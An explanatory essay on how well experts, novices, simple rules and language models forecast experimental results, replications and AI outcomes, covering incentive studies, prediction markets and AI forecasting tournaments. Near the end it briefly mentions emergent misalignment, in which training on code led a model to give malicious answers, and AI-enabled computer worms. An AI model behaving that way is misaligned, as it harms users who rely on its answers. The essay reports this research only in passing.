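In the experiment, 9,861 online workers alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. About 550 workers did each of the 18 versions, which differed in essentially one paragraph of the instructions. Some workers earned a bonus for each 100 points, some earned money for the Red Cross, and some learned that they would see how they ranked against others.

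The forecasters saw the results of three versions, in which workers averaged 1,521 points with no bonus, 2,029 with a bonus of one cent per 100 points and 2,175 with ten cents per 100 points. They then predicted the average score in each of the other 15 versions. The experts were academics in economics and psychology. DellaVigna and Pope chose them mostly from the programs of conferences on behavior and decision-making. Of the 314 experts invited, 208 gave a full set of forecasts.

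| Forecasters | Number | Average person's error, in points | Error of the group's average forecast | Average person's rank correlation | Rank correlation of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 208 | 169 | 93 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Doctoral students in economics | 147 | 171 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Undergraduates | 158 | 188 | 88 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| Business students | 160 | 198 | 101 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
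| Online workers | 762 | 272 | 147 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

The rank correlation measures how well a forecaster put the 15 versions in order. It is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for an order unrelated to the real one.

The academics had smaller errors than the undergraduates, business students and online workers, but they were no better at ranking the versions. A typical online worker was therefore as useful as a typical academic for choosing which incentive to try, because only the ranking matters for that choice.

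DellaVigna and Pope compared the forecasts with random guesses, which missed by 225 points even when restricted to a sensible range. A stronger baseline is to forecast 1,908, the average of the three known results, every time. That would have missed by 129 points, and repeating the middle result, 2,029, would have missed by 154. Both rules would have beaten the average academic, but neither helps in choosing an incentive, because each gives all 15 versions the same forecast.

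Chance accounts for little of the academics' error. With about 550 workers in each version, the average scores have a standard error of about 27 points, so even a perfect forecaster would miss by about 22. The academics' average forecast missed by 93. Its largest error was for a bonus of one cent per 1,000 points. The academics expected workers to score 1,657 points, not much more than they expected with no bonus, but the workers scored 1,883.

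### How experts can win on error and tie on ranking

Suppose three versions of an experiment score 1,600, 1,900 and 2,100. A novice who forecasts 1,300, 1,600 and 1,800 misses by 300 points each time but gets the order right. An expert who forecasts 1,700, 1,650 and 2,000 misses by 150 points on average but puts the first two in the wrong order.

The online workers were more like this novice. A quarter of them forecast at least 200 points too low on average, and almost none of the academics were that far off. If the online workers' average forecast was nearly always too low, adding about 147 points to it each time would have cut its typical error to about 50 points, well below the academics' 93. As with the expert in the worked example at the start, someone would need past forecasts to know how large a correction to make.

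DellaVigna and Pope describe each forecaster's error as a sum of three parts:

Error = shared error + personal offset + noise

The shared error is a mistake that all forecasters make about one version, perhaps because they have read the same misleading study. The personal offset is a forecaster's tendency to guess too high or too low on every version. Noise is the remaining error. The offset doesn't change how a forecaster ranks the versions, so two groups can differ in error but rank the versions equally well.

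The same model explains what averaging can do. If n people forecast independently apart from the shared error, the expected squared error of their average is

A + B/n

A combines the shared error with the group's average offset, and averaging does not reduce it. B combines the differences between people's offsets with the noise. The published squared errors imply that A is about 12,400 and B about 37,400 for the academics. The formula gives a squared error of 19,900 for the average forecast of five academics, close to the 20,046 that DellaVigna and Pope found by drawing groups of five at random.

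For the undergraduates, A is about 9,400 and B about 50,800. One undergraduate is therefore less accurate than one academic, but five undergraduates are about as accurate as five academics, and 20 are slightly more accurate than 20 academics. This is because the academics were less noisy as individuals but shared more of their errors. Online workers have an A of about 23,500, and their average offset is so large that they remain less accurate on this measure at any group size.

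Averaging the forecasts of five academics cut the error from 169 points to 114, enough to beat the rule of always forecasting 1,908. Averaging 20 cut it to 99. The average of all 208 was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics, although on a typical version more than a third of them beat it, and they were different people each time.

### Rank, citations and one trial question

Asking the most eminent academic would not have been a good substitute for averaging forecasts. Full professors' forecasts were off by 16 points more than assistant professors', and associate professors' by 24 points more. Academics with ten times as many citations were off by about 10 points more. There is no sign that eminence makes forecasts better, and these differences don't show that it makes them worse, because they were no longer statistically significant once DellaVigna and Pope considered rank,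 citations and field together.

More specific experience didn't help either. Academics who had published on the topic of a particular version forecast it no better than the others, and the data rule out an improvement of more than about 8 points. Academics who had run their own studies with the same kind of online workers had no advantage. The academics had expected otherwise, thinking that the most cited among them would do better than the rest and that doctoral students would do worse.

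One trial question, about a bonus of four cents per 100 points, was more informative than the other 14. The forecasters already knew the results for one cent and ten cents, so any guess between those two would have been off by at most 103 points. The academics missed by 88 on average. The online workers missed by 265, which means many of them must have guessed outside that range. People who did well on this question also did better on the others, especially among the novices.

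DellaVigna and Pope used this question, together with measures such as confidence and time spent, to predict who would forecast well, and tested the method on people they had not used to develop it. For students and for online workers alike, the average forecast of the fifth predicted to do best missed by 73 points on the other versions. The academics' average forecast missed by 95. Selecting academics in the same way brought no clear gain, probably because they differed less from one another.

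### Machine predictors

Later studies have added language models to this kind of comparison. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts of 24 effects in experiments on how people judge a man or woman who gets angry at work. One such effect was how far a man's anger lowers women's ratings of his warmth.

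| Forecasters | Typical squared error of one forecaster | Squared error of the average forecast | Correlation of the average forecast with the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 researchers | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| 223 people from a university's pool of volunteers | 0.27 to 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.17 | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| GPT-4, asked 50 times | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.89 |

The volunteers were in two groups, so their results are given as ranges. Here too the experts had much smaller errors than the novices, but the novices' average forecast correlated with the results about as well as the experts' did. GPT-4 matched the experts on both measures. GPT-3.5, an older model, had a correlation of only 0.07.

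The high correlations are less impressive than they look because the 24 effects came from only six ratings, such as warmth and competence, each measured for male and female targets and raters. Gender made little difference, so the forecasters were in effect predicting about six things. Lippert and colleagues also knew the results when they wrote GPT-4's instructions, although they used only one set to limit the effect of that knowledge. The comparison includes experts, novices and GPT-4, but no simple rule.

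One group of volunteers could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4 and revise their forecasts, but this helped only a little. Their typical squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23, still far above the 0.09 for GPT-4 alone.

The largest test of this kind is *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). It covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated how various Americans would respond to each version of a survey, and the forecast was the difference in simulated answers between versions. An earlier draft, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, used a slightly different set of effects and found a correlation of 0.85 between the forecasts and the real effects.

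GPT-4's forecasts were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. They stayed accurate for studies not published or posted online before the model's training data ended, so memory of the results can't be the main explanation. On a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, GPT-4's correlations were lower than on the first but comparable to those of pooled experts. These results don't show whether experts forecast better than other people, because the two collections contained different experiments.

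GPT-4 was much less reliable at predicting the size of effects. Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the study, notes that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Like the online workers' low forecasts, this error doesn't change how the effects rank. Bickley adds that combining the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone, as one would expect if they make different mistakes.

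Whether a model beats people can depend on whether researchers compare it with one person or with a group. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* therefore makes both comparisons, first with individual laypeople and academic experts and then with each group's median forecast. Beating a typical expert is much easier than beating a group's median forecast. In the typing study, someone could beat a typical expert by always forecasting 1,908.

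In neuroscience, Luo and colleagues (2024) asked experts and language models to pick a study's real abstract over a version with altered results. The 171 neuroscientists, who averaged 10.1 years of experience, were right 63.4% of the time and the language models 81.4%, according to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*. A model with further training on neuroscience was right 86% of the time, according to Neuroscience News's *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*.

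Picking out an altered abstract is easier than forecasting, because the test-taker sees both candidate results and only has to judge which one fits better with the background and methods. A careless alteration may also clash with the rest of the text. The neuroscientists could use the same clues, so the models' lead on this task is real. But 81% accuracy here doesn't mean that a model could correctly state the result of a new study 81% of the time. The study also had no novice group, so nobody knows how much of the neuroscientists' 63% came from knowing neuroscience.

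Language models have also caught up with human forecasters on questions about world events, the kind that Tetlock asked. In September 2026 an AI system won a season of the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Alexander argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that researchers now need to learn how far this success extends to less traditional questions, such as what will happen if some condition is met. Forecasts of machine-learning experiments are conditional in this way, because they predict what a score will be if someone makes a particular change.

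### What carries over to machine learning

People can rank outcomes well and still misjudge their size, and this seems to hold for predictions about AI too. In METR's trial, programmers could tell which tasks would take longer but misjudged how much AI would help, just as the online workers ranked the incentives well but guessed too low. A laboratory that only needs to know which experiment to run first may therefore lose little by asking less experienced staff, provided it asks several of them. No one has tested this directly in machine learning.

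Averaging forecasts should also help, but only with errors that forecasters don't share. The economists and machine-learning experts who forecast the result of METR's trial made nearly the same large error on average, so adding more forecasters of either kind would have changed the average very little.

Feedback is faster in machine learning than in most of the fields above. A parole officer may wait years to learn whether a prediction was right, while a researcher who trains a small model may know within an hour. Psychologists consider quick, clear feedback one of the conditions for developing skilled intuition, so machine-learning researchers could have better judgment than Meehl's clinicians. But researchers seldom find out that an idea they rejected would have worked, and they can easily misremember predictions they never wrote down.

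Experiments on models are also easy to repeat. DellaVigna and Pope needed about 550 people for each version of their task, whereas *TasteVal* measured its noise floor by rerunning experiments. This ease of repetition also provides the many past cases that a formula needs. For example, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained their predictor on thousands of a model's graded answers.

Such a formula may not last, however. A rule that predicts grades from high-school rank can work for decades because students change slowly, but every year people want forecasts about new AI models. METR's estimate of how AI affected experienced programmers was out of date within about a year. Rapid change creates more cases like Meehl's broken leg, in which someone who knows about a new training method should overrule the formula, but experts won't necessarily spot them. Tetlock's study covered the collapse of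 the Soviet Union, and simple extrapolation still beat the specialists overall.

A correction for a known bias in one set of forecasts may not suit another either. The obvious correction for GPT-4's forecasts of social-science effects is to halve them. Halving Opus 5.5's forecasts of the machine-learning experiments by Bansal and colleagues would raise their squared error from about 54% of the variance in outcomes to about 58%, because those forecasts were only somewhat too extreme. Multiplying them by 0.8 would lower the error to about 51%.

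## Predicting which published findings will hold up

In the typing study, people forecast experimental results they had not seen. Forecasters can also predict whether repeating a published study with new data, called a *replication*, will find the same effect. Machine-learning researchers make this judgment whenever they decide whether to build on someone else's method, but most of the evidence on how well people make it comes from psychology and economics.

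Researchers in those fields usually count a replication as successful if it finds an effect in the same direction as the original, with a *p-value* below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, so a lower value means stronger evidence of an effect.

### How surveys and markets produce a probability

In a survey, each forecaster states the probability that a finding will replicate, and the researchers average the answers. In a prediction market, forecasters trade contracts that pay $1 if the finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% expects a contract to be worth 70 cents on average, so they will buy one at 55 cents. Each purchase pushes the price up and each sale pushes it down, and researchers treat the final price as the group's probability. A survey average usually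 gives everyone equal weight, while people in a market can stake more money on the findings they feel sure about.

The price is not the probability that the effect is real, because a replication can miss a real effect or find a false one by luck:

Price = t × power + (1 − t) × false-positive rate

Here t is the probability that the effect is real, and power is the chance that the replication detects a real effect. If power is 90% and the false-positive rate is 2.5%, a price of 55% implies that t is 60%. At 90% power, even someone who knew which effects were real would mispredict the replication result for about one in ten of them.

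In *The Difference Between “Replicable” and “Not replicable” is not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, Devezer and Buzbas (2026) object that exact replications are rare, so adding up yes-or-no verdicts combines experiments that differ in ways that matter. Forecasters are therefore predicting the result of one particular replication, which may not show whether the original claim is true.

### How accurate experts have been

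The first large test was Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues' *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015). Psychology researchers, from graduate students to professors, each received $100 to bet on replications of studies from three leading journals. Of the 41 replications completed in time, 16 succeeded. The final market price was on the correct side of 50% for 29 of the 41, or 71%. A survey the traders answered beforehand was right on 23 of 40, or 58%, and giving more weight to people who rated themselves more expert lowered this to 50%.

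Always predicting failure would have been right 61% of the time, better than the survey. But the traders didn't know that most of the replications would fail. Their average price implied a 55% chance of success, and always predicting success on that basis would have been right only 39% of the time.

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled this project with three later ones. In one of these, a 2018 project, Camerer and colleagues replicated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The table adds a newer set of 28 classic psychology findings from *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026).

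| Findings | Number | Replicated | Market right | Survey right | Always guessing the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals, 2015 | 41 | 39% | 71% | 58% | 61% |
| Economics experiments, 2016 | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, Many Labs 2 project | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| First four projects pooled | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% | 51% |
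| Classic psychology, 2026 | 28 | 57% | 64% | 64% | 57% |

The pool leaves out one psychology study that had no survey forecast. The forecasters were mainly academics, and none of these projects included a novice group. In the pooled data, the market's lead over the survey could be due to chance (p = 0.29), although market prices were significantly closer to the outcomes on average.

Experts were too optimistic. Prices in the pooled data averaged 63%, but only 49% of the findings replicated. This made predictions of failure much more reliable than predictions of success. Of the 31 findings the markets predicted would fail, 28 did, but of the 72 they predicted would replicate, only 47 did. Some of the other 25 may have been real effects that the replication missed.

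The largest project so far is SCORE, a program funded by the US defense research agency DARPA. Its replications of 164 papers from across the social sciences succeeded 49% of the time, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Two teams collected human forecasts for 3,000 papers, one through markets and surveys and the other through structured group discussion. Mody and colleagues' *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports that, on 37 replications, median accuracy was 73% for markets and surveys and 68% for group discussion. The Center for Open Science gives higher figures, 76% and 78%, because it quotes the best-performing version of each method. The New York Times (2026) reports that experts were right about three-quarters of the time on a larger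 set of 132 replications.

### Laypeople and undergraduates

*Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers, 2020) gave 233 people without a psychology PhD short descriptions of 27 findings and asked which would replicate. People who saw only the descriptions were right 59% of the time. Those who also saw a plain-language label for the strength of the original evidence, such as "moderate", were right 67% of the time.

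The findings came from Many Labs 2 and the *Nature* and *Science* project, where expert markets were right on 80% of all the findings they covered. The gap between the experts and the laypeople overstates the value of expertise, because the laypeople's figures describe individual answers, while a market price combines many people's views. The laypeople read descriptions written by experts, so they didn't have to work out from the original papers what each study had done.

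Marcoci and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025). They gave the same claims to 98 experienced participants, mostly graduate students and working researchers, and to 88 undergraduates. Each person read a claim, made an estimate, discussed it with a small group and then revised the estimate. A separate team ran a market and a survey on the same claims. The market's opening prices came from a formula based on the original p-values. Of the 29 claims with a sufficiently powerful replication, 19 replicated.

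| Forecast | Right out of 29 claims |
|---|---|
| Groups of experienced participants | 64% |
| Groups of undergraduates | 66% |
| Always predicting success | 66% |
| Final market price | 69% |
| Survey average | 72% |
| Opening price, from the p-value | 76% |

Several groups judged each claim, so the figures for the groups are averages. The experienced participants and the undergraduates gave about equally accurate probabilities, although Marcoci and colleagues had expected the experienced participants to do better. The data rule out an average difference of more than 5 percentage points. The undergraduates changed their estimates more after discussion, usually in the right direction.

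This is one of the few studies to include experienced forecasters, novices and a mechanical rule, and the rule scored highest. But there were only 29 claims, and the rule got just two more right than the final market price did. The experienced participants knew research methods and how to judge social-science research, but they were not specialists in the subjects of the claims, which ranged from humor during Italy's lockdown to COVID-19 deaths among older Mexicans. A specialist in each subject might have done better.

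### How much of this a simple rule can recover

In Gordon and colleagues' pooled data, about 74% of findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those with a higher p-value. Anyone could apply the rule of predicting success for the first group and failure for the second in seconds, and it would have been right about 73% of the time, making it as accurate as the market.

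The p-value rule also does about as well as the market and the survey when forecasts are scored as probabilities. The published averages, spreads and correlations imply a Brier score (lower is better) of roughly 0.19 for the market and 0.21 for the survey. Forecasting 74% for the first group and 28% for the second would have scored 0.20, although a forecaster would have needed to know those rates in advance. The market's prices contained information beyond the rule, and lowering every price by 14 percentage points to remove the traders' optimism would have improved the market's score to about 0.17. But traders could see the original p-values, so part of the market's accuracy may reflect the same rule.

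The rule is also less dependable than the pooled figure suggests. On Dreber and colleagues' 41 studies, it was right only 63% of the time, according to the blog Replication Index. It got 81% right in the first of two betting rounds and 42% in the second. A much stricter cutoff raised its overall accuracy to 68%, but the blogger recommended that cutoff after seeing the results.

Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained a more elaborate model, a random forest, on 131 replications, using features such as the original sample size, effect size and p-value, the length of the paper and the number of authors. It was right about 70% of the time on studies held out of training, compared with 57% for always predicting failure. The p-value and effect size were among the most useful features, but a model that used only those two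 was less accurate. Only eight of the 41 *interaction* effects (claims that one factor changes the influence of another) replicated, compared with 48 of the other 90 effects.

Altmejd and colleagues then registered forecasts for the 21 *Nature* and *Science* experiments before anyone had replicated them. The model got 15 right and the market got 18. Always predicting success would have got 13 right, and always predicting failure, the better constant guess in the training data, would have got eight. On this small set, the model's improvement over always predicting success was two-fifths of the market's. The market's probabilities were also significantly closer to the results.

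Later systems also analyze the text of papers. *The Language of Non Replicable Research*, an analysis of 299 studies, found that adding an article's wording to facts about the study and its authors improved predictions. But Rajtmajer and colleagues report in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* that three automated systems built for SCORE could not tell replicable claims from the rest.

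A public competition that began in 2025 has produced better but uneven results. In the first round, none of the 10 teams beat a forecast of 50% for every claim. In the second, after the organizers released the first round's outcomes for training, all 15 teams beat it (Center for Open Science, *predicting replicability challenge round 2 results*). In the third, which used claims from a different project on health behavior, only eight of 15 teams did (Center for Open Science, *predicting replicability challenge round 3 results*). The replication rate had fallen from 55% to 46%, so teams that had learned the earlier rate would have been too optimistic. These counts use each team's best model, chosen after scoring, so they overstate how well the machines did. Combining people and machines may help. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, 2026) found that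 markets combining the two usually matched or beat markets run by software alone.

Such systems could become less accurate if they were used to judge papers. Altmejd and colleagues note that longer papers replicated less often, so authors might shorten their papers without improving the research. AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* criticizes a separate proposal to use machine learning to choose which studies researchers replicate by hand.

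### What it means for a machine-learning result to hold up

SCORE distinguishes *reproducibility*, getting the same result from the same data and analysis, from *replicability*, getting a similar result from new data. In machine learning, rerunning a paper's original code on its dataset tests reproducibility, while trying the method on new data or another model tests replicability. A paper can pass one test and fail the other, so a forecaster has to know which one will be used to judge the forecast.

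Shared code matters a great deal for reproducibility. Among the social-science papers tested in SCORE, researchers approximately reproduced 91% of those that came with both data and code, but only 38% of those whose data they had to reconstruct from public sources. In machine learning, Edward Raff tried to rebuild the methods of 255 papers without using the authors' code, and reported in 2019 that he had succeeded with 63.5%. Always predicting success would have been right for the same share of those papers.

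A method's code can work even if the method is not as good as its paper claims. In 2019, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural-network methods for recommending products or films. They could reproduce seven with reasonable effort, and properly tuned simpler methods often beat six of those seven. An expert who correctly predicted that the code would run could still have been wrong about whether the new method was an improvement.

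Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, by closely following the original procedure. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but those that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. A forecaster who expected the published results to hold would therefore have been mostly right about which models did better but wrong about their scores.

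No well-known study has asked researchers to forecast whether machine-learning results would pass any of these tests. *Replication Markets (2020)* proposed doing so with a separate market for each claim in a paper, and replicating only some of the claims. Wen and colleagues scored forecasts about 45 pairs of research ideas against published results, but nobody reran the experiments, so the study doesn't show how well people can predict which results will hold up.

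A rule like the p-value cutoff would require an estimate of how much results vary between runs. Suppose a new method scores 1 point higher than an old one, and repeated runs of each method have a standard deviation of 1 point. With one run of each, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so the gain could easily be luck. With ten runs of each, it is about 0.45 points, and the gain is more than twice the standard error. The rule can't be applied to a paper that reports a single run, though an expert may know from experience how noisy such experiments are.

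Predicting whether a method will work on a different model may be harder than predicting the result of a direct repeat. Marcoci and colleagues describe an earlier project in which social scientists used a prediction market and a survey to forecast the results of 22 tests of whether established theories would apply in a new setting. Both sets of forecasts were right only half the time.

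## When expert judgment about AI deserves reliance

Experienced people can have excellent judgment about some tasks in their field and poor judgment about others. Two psychologists who disagreed about how far to trust experts tried to explain why. Gary Klein had studied firefighters who could tell when a building was about to collapse, while Daniel Kahneman had studied the mistakes of confident professionals. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that skilled intuition develops only where visible cues have stable links to what happens next and people get enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those links.

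A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck. Good poker players lose many hands, but the best bets pay off over time, so players improve with practice. Share prices are different, because any public clue to a share's future value has already moved the price.

### From tuning a model to forecasting the next one

A researcher tuning a familiar model comes close to meeting both conditions, because the same settings tend to have similar effects from one run to the next and feedback is quick. If experience improves anyone's predictions about AI, it should improve this researcher's, although no study has compared experts with novices on this task.

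Even quick feedback can mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early-20th-century physician who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. A researcher can make a milder version of this mistake by spending a week tuning a favorite method and an hour tuning its rival. The favorite then wins, and the researcher trusts the original hunch even more.

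The link between training data and malicious answers suggests that training a model on a new kind of data may also have consistent effects, but researchers have had little chance to learn them. They get feedback only if someone thinks to ask the trained model about unrelated subjects. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar problem for firefighters in a skyscraper whose heat shielding has unexpected damage. In such cases, an expert may help most by recognizing that the situation is unfamiliar and needs a test.

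Forecasting the next generation of models is harder still. A researcher who has worked through six generations has seen only six outcomes, each produced by partly different methods. Kahneman and Klein consider long-term political forecasting close to impossible. AI is more predictable because some benchmark scores follow a trend for years, but a line fitted to past scores can capture that trend at least as well as an expert's intuition can. Both forecasts can be wrong if a new training method changes the trend.

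The same person may do all three tasks in one week and feel equally sure about each, despite being better at some than others. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among professionals. Auditors, for example, can be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. People can't reliably tell a skilled intuition from a lucky guess by how it feels, so an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. A better guide is how often the expert has made this kind of prediction and learned the result.

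### When averaging forecasts helps

When no single expert has a good record, pooling several forecasts may help. Suppose n people forecast a number that turns out to be y. Let f be one person's forecast and m the average of all the forecasts. Each person's error splits into two parts:

f − y = (f − m) + (m − y)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the group gives the squared distances from m, the squared error of m, and a cross term. The cross term is zero because the distances above and below an average cancel out. Rearranging leaves:

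Squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

The spread is the average squared distance of the forecasts from m. It can't be negative, so the average forecast always does at least as well on this measure as the group's members do on average. How much better it does depends on how much they disagree. The table shows two invented groups forecasting a benchmark score that turns out to be 60.

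| Forecasts | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48, 56, 64, 68 | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| 38, 40, 42, 44 | 366 | 5 | 361 |

The forecasters who gave 48 to 68 made errors in both directions, and these nearly canceled out, partly by luck. If four people's errors are independent and average zero in the long run, the expected squared error of their average is a quarter of an individual's, or about 15 here.

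The forecasters who gave 38 to 44 all guessed low, so averaging their forecasts removed only 5 of the 366 points of squared error. Even with a thousand more forecasters who shared the same bias, the average would still miss by about 19 points. This group would also have looked more trustworthy before the result was known, because its members agreed closely and nobody could yet check how far off they were.

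Pooling forecasts about AI has helped in some cases but not in others. The median forecast in the 2022 tournament beat a typical individual's, but combining experts and superforecasters could not have corrected the benchmark forecasts, because both groups' forecasts were too low. A majority vote among the NLP researchers also did no better than chance. An analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms, reported in EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), suggests that shared bias is a wider problem. Pooled forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

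Adding forecasters can make a group worse. In a summer 2026 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs nearly tied with professional forecasters, while a team of all 274 programs lost to them by a wide margin (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Weak forecasters increase the spread of the group's forecasts, but they can increase the average error by more.

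### Have the studies been unfair to experts?

Researchers are more likely to write about predictions that failed than ones that succeeded. Suppose experts predict 200 experiments and get 180 right. If they write up all 20 surprises but only 20 of the expected results, readers will think experts are right half the time. The emergent misalignment survey has this problem.

Selection of this kind can't explain the errors in METR's trial of programmers or in the benchmark surveys, because the organizers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. But organizers prefer questions that seem uncertain, so even these studies provide little evidence about how often experts are right in their everyday work, where many predictions are easy.

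Experts may also have done badly because they had little time or incentive. The NLP researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair of ideas, and METR's forecasters could earn at most $50. Longer thought might well have helped, as it did for Claude Opus 5.5 when it predicted machine-learning experiments. But the 2022 tournament lasted four months, and individual participants still failed to beat simple rules. Nobody has randomly given some AI experts more time or money than others, which would show how much effort matters. If researchers also make many of their real decisions in a few minutes, the rushed forecasts may fairly represent the judgment they use in their work.

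A more serious objection is that good researchers are skilled at choosing experiments and interpreting the results, which is a separate skill from stating probabilities. An experiment with a 95% chance of success teaches little if it succeeds. Its result carries 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit for an experiment with a 50% chance. A researcher who picks informative experiments will therefore often be wrong about how they turn out.

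*TasteVal* supports this argument in part. The strongest people in that study first measured how much scores varied by chance, a habit that a test of predictions would miss. But choosing an experiment still requires some prediction of what it might show. A researcher who can't tell promising ideas from poor ones will waste many runs, however well they interpret the results. No study has measured both skills in the same people, so it isn't clear how far strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

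Experts may also know which questions matter, and forecasting contests give no credit for that because the organizers supply the questions. Jan Betley's team found emergent misalignment because he asked a model trained on code about its values. In the risk model from GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, the main bottleneck for attackers is a rare kind of software exploit that spreads without any action by the user. Someone who didn't know cybersecurity probably wouldn't have thought to ask about it.

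This is a good reason to have experts write the questions, but not to trust their answers. Researchers could test the claim by having experts and novices each write questions about an upcoming model, then checking whose questions led its developers to change something.

### Machine forecasters as an alternative

Language models can forecast thousands of questions cheaply, and the best systems now compete with very good human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives the figures behind the parity announced in July 2026. In tests of whether each system was as accurate as superforecasters, the p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and about 0.15 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A high p-value means that the data don't show a difference, but one may still exist.

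The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round for the fall of 2026. Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams usually do better than individuals. It also suspects that some systems copy prediction markets. Forecasts from one earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been given.

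Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by having professionals and AI programs answer the same new questions each season. On yes-or-no questions, its score is:

Score = 100 × ln(AI team's probability ÷ professionals' probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred, so a negative average means that the professionals did better. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. If every question had been yes-or-no, a score of −20 would mean that the AI team typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −0.26 would mean about 0.3% less. The professionals' summer lead was small enough that chance could easily explain it (p = 0.935). Wilson also ranked people and programs individually, and four of the ten professionals beat every program.

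These contests mostly cover subjects such as elections, prices and company announcements, so they don't directly test forecasts of how a model will behave. A system that relies on market prices would also lack that information when forecasting an unpublished experiment, which has no market.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested how well language models predict how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. For each prediction, one model played five experts, and the forecast was the average of their estimates. The prompt included descriptions of the agents and tasks, along with other results from the same benchmark. On three benchmarks, forecasts from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 points for a baseline that predicted the average of the other agents' results.

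Most of the models' advantage came from knowing which agent they were judging. On two of the benchmarks, the correlation between predictions and results was above 0.9 with full information but below zero when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark. A model can infer a lot from the name of a well-known system, but an unreleased one has no reputation yet. On one benchmark, the error was largest when the agent being predicted was better than every agent the model had seen, as is usually the case when forecasting the next generation. The simulated experts' ranges contained the true result only 39% to 80% of the time. No people made the same predictions, so these results can't be compared with human performance.

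Machine forecasters may be most useful because they can answer many questions. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that a single probability is hard to act on because decision-makers also want to know what would raise or lower it. A panel of experts would be slow and expensive to consult about 50 variations of a training plan, while a language model could assess them all in an afternoon. Someone would still have to run a few of the variations to check the model's accuracy.

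### Risk estimates that nobody can score

Developers and researchers rely heavily on experts to estimate dangers that have not yet occurred. They often use the *Delphi method*, in which experts separately give estimates and reasons, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. A typical study takes three or four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used a version of this method to estimate how much AI increases the harm from cyberattacks. They built nine models of different kinds of attack, each with the same basic structure:

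Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI for one of the nine models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. To produce more estimates, the researchers used language models to simulate the experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

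Multiplying estimates compounds shared errors more than independent ones. If each of the four estimates is typically off by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of about four. If all four are twice as high as they should be, the product is 16 times too high. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions for now.

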